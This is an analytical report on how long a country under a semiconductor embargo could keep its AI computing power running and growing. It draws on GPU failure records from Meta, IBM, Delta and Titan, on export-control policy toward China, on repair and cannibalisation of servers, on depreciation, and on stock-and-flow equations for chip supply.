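# How long an embargoed country could run on the chips, fabs and spare parts it already has

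## What an embargo stops and what it leaves in place

In a semiconductor embargo, supplier countries refuse to sell another country chips, or the machines, spare parts, materials and engineering help it needs to make its own. The country can still use the chips already in its data centres, and its chip factories can keep producing for as long as their machines run and their materials last. Each of these reserves has a runway, which is the time from the start of the embargo until the reserve can no longer sustain a stated level of output.

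The question matters because companies train and run AI models on AI chips, specialised processors such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series, and no country makes the most advanced ones entirely by itself. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading in AI might outgrow all the others combined, though it could not make chips alone without a large short-term loss. Other countries could therefore cut it off while it is growing fast and before it can supply itself. What it could do until then would depend on what it had inside its borders when the embargo began.

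### From design to data centre

Engineers first design a chip using electronic design automation software, which manages the billions of transistors (tiny switches) on a modern chip. They also reuse ready-made blocks of circuitry under licence. Design needs little physical infrastructure but accounts for about half of the value added in the whole chain, according to the OECD's *Promoting the Growth of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in the Philippines*. The imports at this step are software and licences, and a country that loses them still has the designs it has finished.

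The physical work starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon that specialist producers slice from a purified crystal. Many countries import blank wafers too. A fab is a factory that makes chips on these wafers, and *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the process. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Lithography then prints the circuit pattern by shining light through a patterned plate, changing the resist where the light lands. Etching machines cut that pattern into the film with gases or chemical baths, and ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to tune how well it conducts. Measuring machines check for errors along the way. The fab repeats these steps for dozens of layers, and a wafer can take more than three months to finish.

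Fabrication draws on the widest range of imports. Five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking machines: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. That figure comes from *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to the US Congress by a former official who worked on the export controls. The machines contain vacuum pumps, radio-frequency generators, gas-delivery units and lenses, many from other suppliers, and the machine makers send engineers to keep them running. Fabrication also requires imported materials, including up to 500 specialty chemicals for some chips, according to the OECD.

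Lithography gets the most attention because it limits how small transistors can be. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is proportional to λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nanometres. The best, immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the focus at the same wavelength. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* puts the NA of the company's finest DUV optics at 1.35, so λ/NA is 193/1.35, or about 143 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and with ASML's newest mirrors (an NA of 0.55) the ratio falls to about 25 nanometres. Only ASML makes EUV machines for sale, and it has never sold one to China.

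A fab without EUV can still print fine features by multipatterning, which takes more machine time because it exposes one layer several times with slightly different patterns. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) reports that on a 7-nanometre process (a label for a generation of technology, no longer a measured width), one EUV exposure can replace three or four rounds of DUV patterning. At 5 nanometres, doing without EUV might take as many as a hundred separate steps. An embargoed country's DUV machines would therefore produce fewer wafers as its chips became more advanced, and each wafer would wear the machines more.

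The individual chips cut from a wafer are called dies, and the share of them that work is the yield. If defects fall at random with density D, the simplest model gives a yield of e^(−DA) for dies of area A, so larger dies have lower yields. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, gives an example in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, used two logic dies (the ones that do the computing) of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor uses two of about 400. Somala thinks yield was the likely reason, since many of the older dies reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, while the new ones rely much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. At an assumed density of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the smaller size would raise yield from about 26 to 45 percent.

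An AI chip also needs fast memory beside the logic. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Packaging then joins the logic and memory on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that TSMC does this for the leading American designs. A country can therefore use foreign suppliers for just part of an AI chip's production, by importing logic dies or HBM stacks or by sending its own dies abroad for packaging.

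The last step is the data centre, where operators wire thousands of finished chips together. The imports at this step are the chips themselves and networking gear. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before. So a country with its own fabs and packaging plants would keep receiving chips for some months from wafers it had started before the cut-off, whereas a country that packages abroad might be unable to get its dies back.

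### Stock, flow and upkeep

An embargo can affect any one of three things without affecting the others, at least at first: the stock of chips in a country's data centres, the flow of chips its factories complete each month, and the upkeep (parts, servicing and materials) that keeps that flow from falling.

If a country has N working chips, and over a month a fraction f of them fails permanently and F new ones arrive, it will have (1 − f)N + F chips the next month. With no new chips, the stock shrinks by the fraction f every month. The stock holds steady when F equals fN, so a country whose fabs could only replace failed chips would keep all its computing power but could not add to it.

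An embargoed country's runway, the time it could run on what it already has, depends on the level of output it needs to sustain. Computing power for AI has grown 3.3-fold a year worldwide since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If that pace continued, a country that held its stock constant would lose about 70 percent of its share of the world total in one year, even if none of its chips failed. It might be able to keep running its existing AI models for a long time but fall behind its rivals almost immediately.

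The scarcest component limits how many AI chips a country can make. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. A country with 1,000 good logic dies and 2,000 HBM stacks could build 250 such chips, leaving half the dies unused. More lithography machines would not raise that number. *The chip landscape*, an OECD study of the world's wafer capacity, also finds limited scope for moving production between plants. A country's total wafer capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many AI chips it can make.

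A fab uses up photoresist, gases and other consumables with every wafer, so when a material with no substitute runs out, production of the chips that need it stops. Losing the maker's parts and engineers has a more gradual effect. Machines' uptime (the share of time they are fit to run production) falls at a rate that depends on local skill and the stock of spares. A fab may have years of one reserve and weeks of another, and the one that runs out first limits how long it can keep producing.

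### What each kind of embargo removes

Supplier countries have several things they can withhold, and each takes something different away.

| What suppliers withhold | What the country loses | What it still has |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Foreign additions to its stock | Installed chips and whatever its own fabs make |
| Foreign dies, HBM and packaging | Chips it cannot complete alone | Stored components and wholly domestic chips |
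| New chipmaking machines | Foreign tools for more capacity or finer processes | Existing machines, with their makers' support |
| Parts and servicing | Repair, adjustment and upgrades by the makers | Machines that local engineers can keep going |
| Materials | Inputs to each new wafer | Stored materials and domestic substitutes |

An embargo generally has deeper effects as it extends from chips to the machines that make them, and then to servicing those machines. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that withholding chips limits what China can acquire today, whereas withholding machines limits what it can produce for years afterwards. Withholding service also affects machines that the country has already bought.

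Real embargoes block some sales and services and allow others. In testimony in November 2025, McGuire said the United States barred its firms from selling any tools to China's advanced fabs, servicing the tools already there, or selling components to most of the major Chinese toolmakers. The Netherlands and Japan withheld the most advanced machines from all of China but still sold it some immersion DUV machines. They also placed few restrictions on servicing, so their engineers kept working inside the advanced fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei.

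Other suppliers can also step in if only one stops selling. McGuire reports that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers closed to American firms, while their total revenue from China grew by half. Replacing a supplier is harder in lithography, because a fab that has built its process around ASML's machines cannot easily get parts elsewhere.

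The damage a full service ban would do is less certain. McGuire judges that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML, and CNAS reports that experts expect China to struggle. Both were arguing for tighter controls, and neither says how long the decline would take. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would extend the ban to allied sales and servicing at these fabs. It was still a proposal in November 2026, when the Dutch government called its reach unacceptable, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

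### China and the United States

China has many chipmaking machines but comparatively few AI chips. According to McGuire, it bought 90 immersion DUV machines from ASML in 2024, about 70 percent of the firm's worldwide total for that type, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. It has no commercial EUV machine. According to doc.surf's *Extreme ultraviolet lithography*, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype, with working chips expected between 2028 and 2030. Epoch AI expects China's efforts to make advanced lithography machines to succeed only after 2030. For now, SMIC makes its best chips by multipatterning, and the tightest limit on Huawei's output is HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding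 smuggled chips. Counting by location instead, Epoch AI found that China had 15 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025. Location is the better guide for an embargo, because a government can requisition chips on its territory regardless of who owns them.

The United States is in nearly the opposite position. It had about three-quarters of GPU cluster performance on its territory in that same count, and five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. But TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. The United States makes only about 10 percent of the chips it consumes, according to *Presidential Proclamation* (2026), VATupdate's summary of a White House order on chip imports. That figure covers all chips, so it understates how much the country relies on Taiwan for AI chips. TechSpot reported that when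 TSMC's new fab in Arizona produced its first AI chip wafer for Nvidia, the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. American fabs also depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands and other tools from Japan. Other countries depend on American tools and parts too, since three of the five big toolmakers are American and the advanced machines of ASML and Tokyo Electron contain parts that only American firms make. An embargo would therefore leave the United States with a very large stock of AI chips, a small flow of new ones, and a domestic toolmaking industry that lacks some important tools.

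## How long installed AI chips last

An AI chip has a physical life, an accounting life and an economic life, and people often confuse the three. Its physical life ends when it breaks and nobody can repair it. Its accounting life ends when the company that owns it finishes writing off the purchase price, on a schedule set in advance, whether or not the chip still works. Its economic life ends when newer equipment does the same work so much more cheaply that the owner is better off replacing it.

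Under an embargo, only physical failure sets a hard limit on how long chips last. Accounting schedules do not affect the hardware, and obsolescence matters much less if the owner cannot buy anything newer. The relevant number is therefore the failure rate, the share of chips lost for good each year (the fraction f in the stock equation above, taken over a year). However, operators mostly publish how often hardware faults interrupt their work.

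### Faults in Meta's training runs

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes training a large language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times in 54 days, 419 of them unplanned. Meta attributed 148 of the unplanned stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

Those 220 faults amount to 1.34 percent of the GPUs in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year. If 9 percent of the remaining chips failed every year, about 75 percent (0.91³) would still work after three years.

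This calculation overstates permanent loss because it counts every fault as a dead chip. In a training run, thousands of GPUs exchange results after every step, and one that stops responding can halt all the others. Meta was counting those halts, and many of the faults behind them leave the GPU usable. For example, *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, explains that an uncorrectable memory error can end the program using the memory while the GPU stays fit to run a new copy. It cites production data in which a restart on the same hardware was enough for 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and for 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. These shares are far apart and cover all job failures, so they can't simply be applied to Meta's 220 GPU faults. Some of the failures that a restart did not clear needed only a hardware reset, and technicians could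 repair others.

A single bad machine can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job that ran on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical errors and silently corrupted results interrupted the job 37 times, and Meta traced all of these interruptions to seven servers.

That later job also had fewer GPU faults for its size. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions, an average of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. High-bandwidth memory caused 155 of them, and the GPUs' computing circuits caused 50. Assuming eight GPUs to a server, the count covers about 74 days, and those 205 faults come to roughly 3 percent of the GPUs a year. Another 122 interruptions came from devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections, and some of those devices were GPUs. Counting all 122 would raise the rate to about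 5 percent.

The researchers attribute the fall in computing faults to fixes for particular problems and to "aggressive isolation" of GPUs that malfunctioned. The isolation makes the 3 percent harder to interpret. A GPU that Meta has pulled out of the cluster causes no further interruptions, but an embargoed country that did the same would have one fewer chip until someone repaired it. The interruption count may therefore miss some permanent losses, even though it exaggerates them in another way.

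Fault rates in a new cluster can also fall steeply as its operators learn. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says that the small language model's team cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by targeting recurring problems such as memory errors. If every failure were permanent, even 0.1 percent a day would remove about 30 percent of a cluster in a year. That loss seems too high, so the rate probably counts faults rather than dead machines.

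### Fleets with longer records

Meta's counts cover weeks. For an embargo that might last years, longer records are more useful, even from smaller fleets.

IBM tracked its Vela cluster for two years. According to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), about 2 percent of the servers crashed in an average month, and as many as 5 percent in the worst case. The main cause was failure of the baseboard, the large circuit board that carries a server's GPUs. IBM had to take these servers out of the cluster, and the vendor fixed or replaced most of them. The most frequent fault overall was a slowdown in the link between a GPU and the rest of its server, which a reset fixed at least 95 percent of the time.

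The longest public record for fairly recent GPUs comes from Delta, a research system at the University of Illinois. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analysed 855 days of logs from 848 Nvidia A40 and A100 GPUs. The logs held 63,253 errors, or about 75 per GPU, but a few chips produced most of them. The largest category, memory errors that the GPU failed to contain, had 38,905 entries, 99 percent of them from a single GPU.

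Very few of Delta's GPUs seem to have needed replacing for memory faults. These chips have spare rows of memory cells that can replace faulty ones. Six GPUs had double-bit errors (which the chip can detect but not correct), and four ran out of usable spares. Cui and colleagues think the operators probably replaced them. That makes at most ten chips, or about 1 percent, in well over two years. The figure excludes GPUs lost to other kinds of fault, and the A100s were busy only about 51 percent of the time and the A40s about 40 percent. A company training models around the clock should expect more wear.

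Cui and colleagues also estimate that a large job would need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than it uses, to make up for time lost to failures. They simulated a month-long job that needs 800 GPUs at the same time, with a 1 percent chance of a GPU failure each hour. The operator needs 20 percent extra if each recovery takes 40 minutes, but only 5 percent if it takes five minutes. These percentages are not death rates, because the simulation does not assume that failed GPUs are permanently lost.

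Delta's 320 H100s were too new to have a proper failure record, but the early signs were a little worrying. They had ten double-bit errors and five failures to switch in a spare memory row, even though they were busy only about 20 percent of the time. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, possibly because each H100 had more than twice the memory. High-bandwidth memory was the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. A data centre's technicians cannot replace a bad memory stack, because it sits in the same package as the processor.

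### What happened when one fleet grew old

All of these GPUs were young. The evidence on ageing comes mainly from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. Titan is the closest of these cases to an embargo, because Nvidia had stopped making the K20X by the time large numbers began to fail.

For the first two years or so, GPU faults interrupted a job on the Titan supercomputer about once a week. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* reports that failures began to climb in the second half of 2015 and that, at the peak, the machine lost an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. Titan had then been in service for about three and a half years. Oak Ridge, Nvidia and the system's builder, Cray, traced the problem to a manufacturing defect on the card that carried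 the GPU, not in the GPU chip itself. Heat made the defect worse, so cards at the top of a cabinet, where the air was hottest, failed sooner than those lower down.

Nvidia at first expected to replace only some of the cards, but enough were found or made again for Oak Ridge to have replaced 9,500 by July 2017. An embargoed country could not count on getting replacements like this.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studied the lifetimes of individual GPUs in the Titan supercomputer. Of 19,319 GPUs in the older batch, 4,220 (22 percent) recorded one of the two main types of failure, most commonly at around three and a half years. The other 78 percent includes thousands of GPUs that Oak Ridge removed before they could fail, so it is not a survival rate. Few of the replacements failed before Titan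 closed in 2019.

The table converts these records into annual rates. The last column shows the result if the rate stayed constant for three years and every event was a permanent loss. That assumption is wrong for most rows, but it puts them on the same scale.

| Fleet and event | Annual rate | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run: GPU and memory faults (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 9% of GPUs | 75% |
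| Later Meta job: GPU and memory faults (Salpekar and colleagues) | 3% of GPUs | 91% |
| Vela: server crashes (*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*) | 22% of servers | 48% |
| Delta: probable replacements for memory faults (Cui and colleagues) | 0.5% of GPUs | 98% |
| Titan, early years: GPU faults that stopped jobs (Zimmer and colleagues) | 0.3% of GPUs | 99% |
| Titan at its peak: nodes lost (Zimmer and colleagues) | 23% of GPUs | 45% |

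For the first three years of a chip's life, an annual loss of around 3 percent seems a reasonable estimate, and 9 percent a pessimistic one. After that the evidence is thin. Titan's failure rate rose about eightyfold from its early years to its peak, so a low rate in a young fleet is a poor guide to its fourth or fifth year. But that rise came from a defect in one batch of cards, so it doesn't show that GPUs in general wear out at three and a half years. An average failure rate also leaves out the risk of such a defect. If most of a country's computing power comes from one model of chip, a defect in that model could disable much of it within a year or two, when the country couldn't get replacements.

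### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

People arguing about whether the AI boom can last sometimes cite a much shorter lifespan for data-centre GPUs under heavy load, of one or two years and three at most. If that were true, an embargoed country would lose nearly all its installed AI chips within three years.

The software blogger Sean Goedecke traced the claim that datacenter GPUs last three years at most to a social media post by Tech Fund, an anonymous technology investor. The post quoted an unnamed person, described as a principal AI architect at Google, who said of a GPU under constant high use, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". The claim spread when Shilov reported on the post in the Tom's Hardware article *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. Shilov wrote that Tom's Hardware could not verify who the speaker was, but found the claim plausible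 because these chips give off 700 watts or more of heat.

Shilov then applied Meta's Llama 3 figures, which fit the claim badly. He calculated from them that the same 9 percent of GPUs would fail each year, or about 27 percent over three years, so roughly three-quarters would still be working when the architect expected them all to have failed. If GPUs failed at a constant rate that left only 5 percent working after three years, Meta would have lost about 2,250 of its 16,384 GPUs in 54 days. That is ten times the number of faults it counted, and not all of those faults were permanent.

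Meta's H100s were too new to show whether chips run well for a year or two and then fail together. The records from IBM and Delta suggest that A100s don't, since both cover two years or more and neither describes a mass die-off. Customers were still renting A100s in December 2025, more than five years after Nvidia launched the model, although some of those units must have been much younger. Titan did have a wave of failures in its fourth year, but most of its GPUs had not failed by then. The architect may have meant how long a GPU stays worth using at a company like Google. Either way, the claim is one unidentified person's guess, and the available data contradict it as a statement about when chips physically fail.

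### Repair, spare pools and cannibalisation

The computing power a country loses to each fault depends on what its technicians can repair. The vendor handled most of IBM's failed baseboards, while IBM's own staff replaced ordinary memory modules and got those servers running again relatively quickly. Under an embargo that included servicing, a failed baseboard would stay broken unless local engineers learned to fix it.

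Moving parts between servers, or cannibalisation, could recover much of the computing power that would otherwise be lost. Suppose 3 percent of GPUs fail each year and a server is useful only with all eight of its GPUs. The chance that all eight survive the year is 0.97⁸, or 78 percent, so 22 percent of the servers would be out of action even though 97 percent of the GPUs still worked. (IBM's 2 percent a month would remove about the same share of servers in a year, so the two figures are consistent if a typical crash involves a single GPU.) After three years, only 48 percent of the servers would be intact, but 91 percent of the GPUs would still work. Technicians who could use the good GPUs from broken servers to complete others would therefore keep nearly twice as much computing power running.

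The benefit is even greater at higher failure rates. At 9 percent a year, only about 10 percent of servers would have all eight GPUs working after three years, while 75 percent of the GPUs would still work. Operators could also run some servers with fewer than eight working GPUs, so they would lose less than these figures imply even if they couldn't move parts between servers.

Cannibalisation is easiest where each GPU is a separate module that plugs into the board, as in standard A100 and H100 servers. Some newer designs combine the GPU with other parts. Delta's H100s, for example, are joined to the server's main processor in a unit called the GH200, so a fault in one may put the other out of use too. Technicians also need diagnostic software to identify the failed part, and firmware that will accept a part from another machine.

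The evidence from Titan on deeper repairs is mixed. Min and colleagues link the failures to bad resistors on the GPU boards, and a resistor is a cheap and simple part. Yet Zimmer and colleagues report that technicians could not easily repair the component and had to replace the whole module. Oak Ridge could still get new modules, and IBM could still call its vendor, so neither had much reason to find out what engineers could repair without that help. A country with thousands of idle GPUs and no other source of GPUs would have a strong reason to try.

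Operators already hold spares, but only enough for normal conditions. IBM keeps about 10 percent of its nodes as a buffer, which it refills by repairing nodes or adding new ones. Without refills, the buffer would last about five months if 2 percent of nodes crashed each month, and two months at the worst rate of 5 percent. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter language model on 60 nodes with only four spares. Hardware problems occurred almost every week, so without repairs the spares might have lasted about a month. A cluster can still run after its spares are gone, but it shrinks with every further loss.

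Operators can also limit the harm from unreliable chips by choosing which jobs run on them. In a simplified model of Titan, Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 nodes would average 11 hours between failures if it used only old GPUs, and 57 hours if it used only new ones. They changed the scheduling software to favour newer GPUs for the largest jobs, leaving more of the older ones for small jobs and work that needed no GPU. In simulation, this gave large jobs 33 percent more hours on reliable GPUs. Oak Ridge began using the method in July 2017.

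Large training runs are the hardest to sustain, because one fault can stop many chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that with 100,000 GPUs a failure would occur every 18 minutes and restarting everything would take ten of those minutes, leaving only 44 percent of the time for training. They divide the GPUs into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that a fault stops only one group. This raised productive time to 80 percent. A country with an ageing fleet could keep training large models this way as faults became more common, although it would still lose the chips that failed permanently.

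Chip failures disrupt the running of a finished model less than they disrupt training. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system that Huawei built for its Ascend chips, on the assumption that a failed chip may never return to service. When a chip fails, the system moves its work to the others and resumes in about 10 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for a full restart of a model running on 80 chips. The system is for models made up of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, which it spreads across the chips. If a failed chip held the only copy of some experts, the model can run without them. In tests on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, losing one expert in 32 made little difference to accuracy. Permanently losing a chip therefore reduces the capacity of a service like this by roughly that chip's share of the hardware.

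Finally, an operator can try to slow the failures. Heat was the main contributor on Titan, which suggests that better cooling, or running chips below full power, would make them last longer. The unnamed architect in Shilov's article also recommended lighter use. Lighter use means less computing now in exchange for more later, and an embargoed country that expected its own factories to catch up in a few years might not want to make that trade.

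### Depreciation schedules

Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected useful life. A $30,000 chip costs $10,000 a year on a three-year schedule and $5,000 a year on a six-year one, so a longer schedule makes current profits look better even though the chip is the same.

The largest cloud companies now write off their servers over a longer period than they used to. According to theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, Amazon wrote off servers over three years in 2017, four in 2020, five in 2022 and six in 2024. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both went from four years to six in 2023. Converge Digest's *Google extends estimated life of network equipment to 6 years* (2023) also reports Alphabet's change. Most of these changes came before AI chips made up such a large share of the companies' purchases.

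Critics say that six years is too long a period over which to depreciate AI chips, and that companies using it are overstating their profits. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) argues that GPUs stay useful for much longer than the critics claim, as ordinary processors did. Both sides are arguing about how fast the chips lose market value. A six-year schedule could be wrong even if every chip ran for ten years, because the chips might sell for little after the fourth.

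### When to retire a chip, with and without replacements

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, an article by Mihir Kshirsagar, argues that owners should replace working chips once new ones are sufficiently more efficient. Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year, and each one does more computing per watt. Many data centres can't get more electricity, so every old chip takes up power that a new one could use better. Kshirsagar thinks a chip may be competitive for the most demanding work for only one or two years.

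The rule is easy to write down. Let V be the value of an old chip's output over a year, E its electricity and R its repairs. Suppose that new chips would do m times as much computing on the same power, and that they cost K a year to own and maintain. The old chip earns V − E − R, and the new ones would earn mV − E − K. The electricity cancels out, and replacement pays when

(m − 1)V > K − R.

An embargo on new chips removes that option. The owner can then only run the old chip or switch it off, and running it pays as long as

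V > E + R.

An H100 can earn far more than its electricity costs. With its share of the server, it draws about 1.4 kilowatts, or 12,264 kilowatt-hours over a year of continuous use. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $980 a year, or 11 cents an hour. Princeton CITP gives a rental price of $2.10 an hour on 17 December 2025, or about $18,400 over a full year, so electricity costs about 5 percent of what the chip could earn. Even if the chip were rented for just half the year and cooling added 30 percent to the power bill, it would earn about seven times the cost of a full year's power.

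Suppose new chips were on sale that did three times as much computing per watt. If the price of computing stayed the same, replacing an H100 would be profitable if the new chips cost less than about $36,800 a year for each H100 they replaced, ignoring repairs. An owner might therefore scrap a working chip that earns more than $17,000 a year after electricity costs, but would keep it under an embargo.

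Kshirsagar argues that rental prices had already fallen to little more than operating costs. That seems unlikely when electricity costs only 11 cents an hour, unless other costs are very large. Some of those costs, such as the building and the network, are also already paid for, so they shouldn't affect the decision to switch a chip off. The argument is stronger as a forecast. Kshirsagar quotes an estimate that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient. If competition passed all of that gain on to customers, an H100's output would be worth only about 8 cents an hour, less than its electricity costs. If Blackwell chips were only three times as efficient, that output would be worth 70 cents an hour, and the H100 would still be well worth running.

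Prices would fall that far only if newer chips reached the market in large numbers, and an embargo on AI chips prevents that inside the country. Computing power there would probably become more expensive as demand grew and supply did not. The main exception would be if customers could still rent newer chips in foreign data centres. Domestic prices might then keep falling, and a private owner might switch old chips off, though a government worried about losing foreign access too could pay to keep them running.

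By the same reasoning, an embargo makes more repairs worthwhile. A broken H100 that could earn $17,400 a year after electricity would justify a $5,000 repair even if the repair lasted only six months. An owner who could buy new chips might throw it away instead. Failure rates from companies that can buy replacements may therefore overstate how many chips an embargoed country would lose, since some of the chips those companies discard would be worth repairing.

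An embargoed operator would still switch off some working chips. If electricity were scarce, it would run the chips that do the most computing per watt and leave the oldest idle. It might also dismantle a server for parts, for instance when its last few working GPUs could replace failed ones in several other servers.

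## How far a fixed stock of chips can carry growth

An embargoed country could probably keep most of its AI chips running for several years. However, the countries that lead in AI are used to doubling or tripling their computing power each year, and keeping existing chips running provides none of that growth. Under an embargo, they would have to get it from their own factories, better use of the chips they have, or better software.

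### The stock equation

The monthly stock equation given earlier works for years too, with imports counted separately from domestic output. If K is a country's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, it changes over a year by

ΔK = F + M − δK,

where F is now domestic output alone, M is imports and δ is the yearly failure rate: about 3 percent for young chips, or 9 percent on the pessimistic estimate.

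If F and M are both zero, the stock shrinks by δ every year. If δ is 9 percent, half the stock is left after about seven years. At 3 percent, half would be left after 23 years, but nobody has run a GPU fleet for nearly that long, and the failures on Titan show that a low rate may not last. If a country's stock had grown 2.6-fold in the year before the embargo, more than 60 percent of its computing power would be less than a year old. Losses would probably be low at first, but any defect that appears with age would later affect most of the stock at about the same time.

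If domestic factories make a constant number of chips each year, the stock moves towards F/δ, the level at which new chips exactly replace failed ones. For a country that starts with a million chips, and loses 9 percent of its stock and makes 300,000 chips each year, this limit is 300,000/0.09, or about 3.3 million. The stock approaches it slowly, reaching 1.21 million after one year and 1.40 million after two. If the country had expected its stock to grow 2.5-fold a year, it would have planned for 2.5 million and 6.25 million chips at those points. After ten years of embargo it would have only about 2.4 million, fewer than it had planned to have after one.

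The stock grows at a rate of (F + M)/K − δ, so constant output produces a smaller percentage increase each year as K gets larger. To keep the stock growing 2.5-fold a year with 9 percent losses, the country must add 1.59K in the first year and 2.5 times the previous year's addition in each later year.

### How much computing power is in each country

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100s. The method uses rated speeds, which can differ from the speeds chips reach on real work.

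Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The best evidence on where they went is Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), which uses customs records and domestic production to estimate that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Applying those shares to the 2025 total gives roughly 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China. The American share has been rising, and reached 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

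China's 10 percent is lower than the 15 percent of cluster performance that Epoch AI found in May 2025, probably because the methods differ. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems compiled from public data, so shares calculated from it depend on which systems people have disclosed. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data to July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. Customs records also conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling.

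A second calculation gives a similar total for China. The 5 percent share that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 comes to a little over a million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by then, with a 90 percent confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Together these make about 1.7 million, which is reasonably close to 2 million given that wide range. The smuggling estimate also suggests that an embargo might not reduce M to zero.

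China's chips are also weaker on average. 何 reports that the country has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. A chip there provides about half as much computing power as one elsewhere, so China would have to power, house and repair about twice as many chips for the same output.

Past Chinese production illustrates the F/δ limit. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sold Ascend chips equivalent to about 45,000 H100s in each of the first three quarters of 2024, a rate of 180,000 a year. If 9 percent of chips were lost each year, that output would sustain a stock of 2 million, almost exactly what China had at the end of 2025. At 3 percent losses, it would eventually sustain 6 million, but a stock of 2 million would grow by only 6 percent in the first year. These figures are not a forecast, because the 2024 chips relied partly on foreign components and Huawei's output has risen since.

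Imports can matter more than domestic output even over a short period. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200s, if the United States allowed their export in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so those imports alone would exceed China's stock at the end of 2025.

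### How fast the world's stock is growing

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The two rates are already close. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and its growth over the year was 2.6-fold in a November 2026 estimate from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, used earlier to calculate a lost world share, includes the 2023 surge and now looks too high as a forecast.

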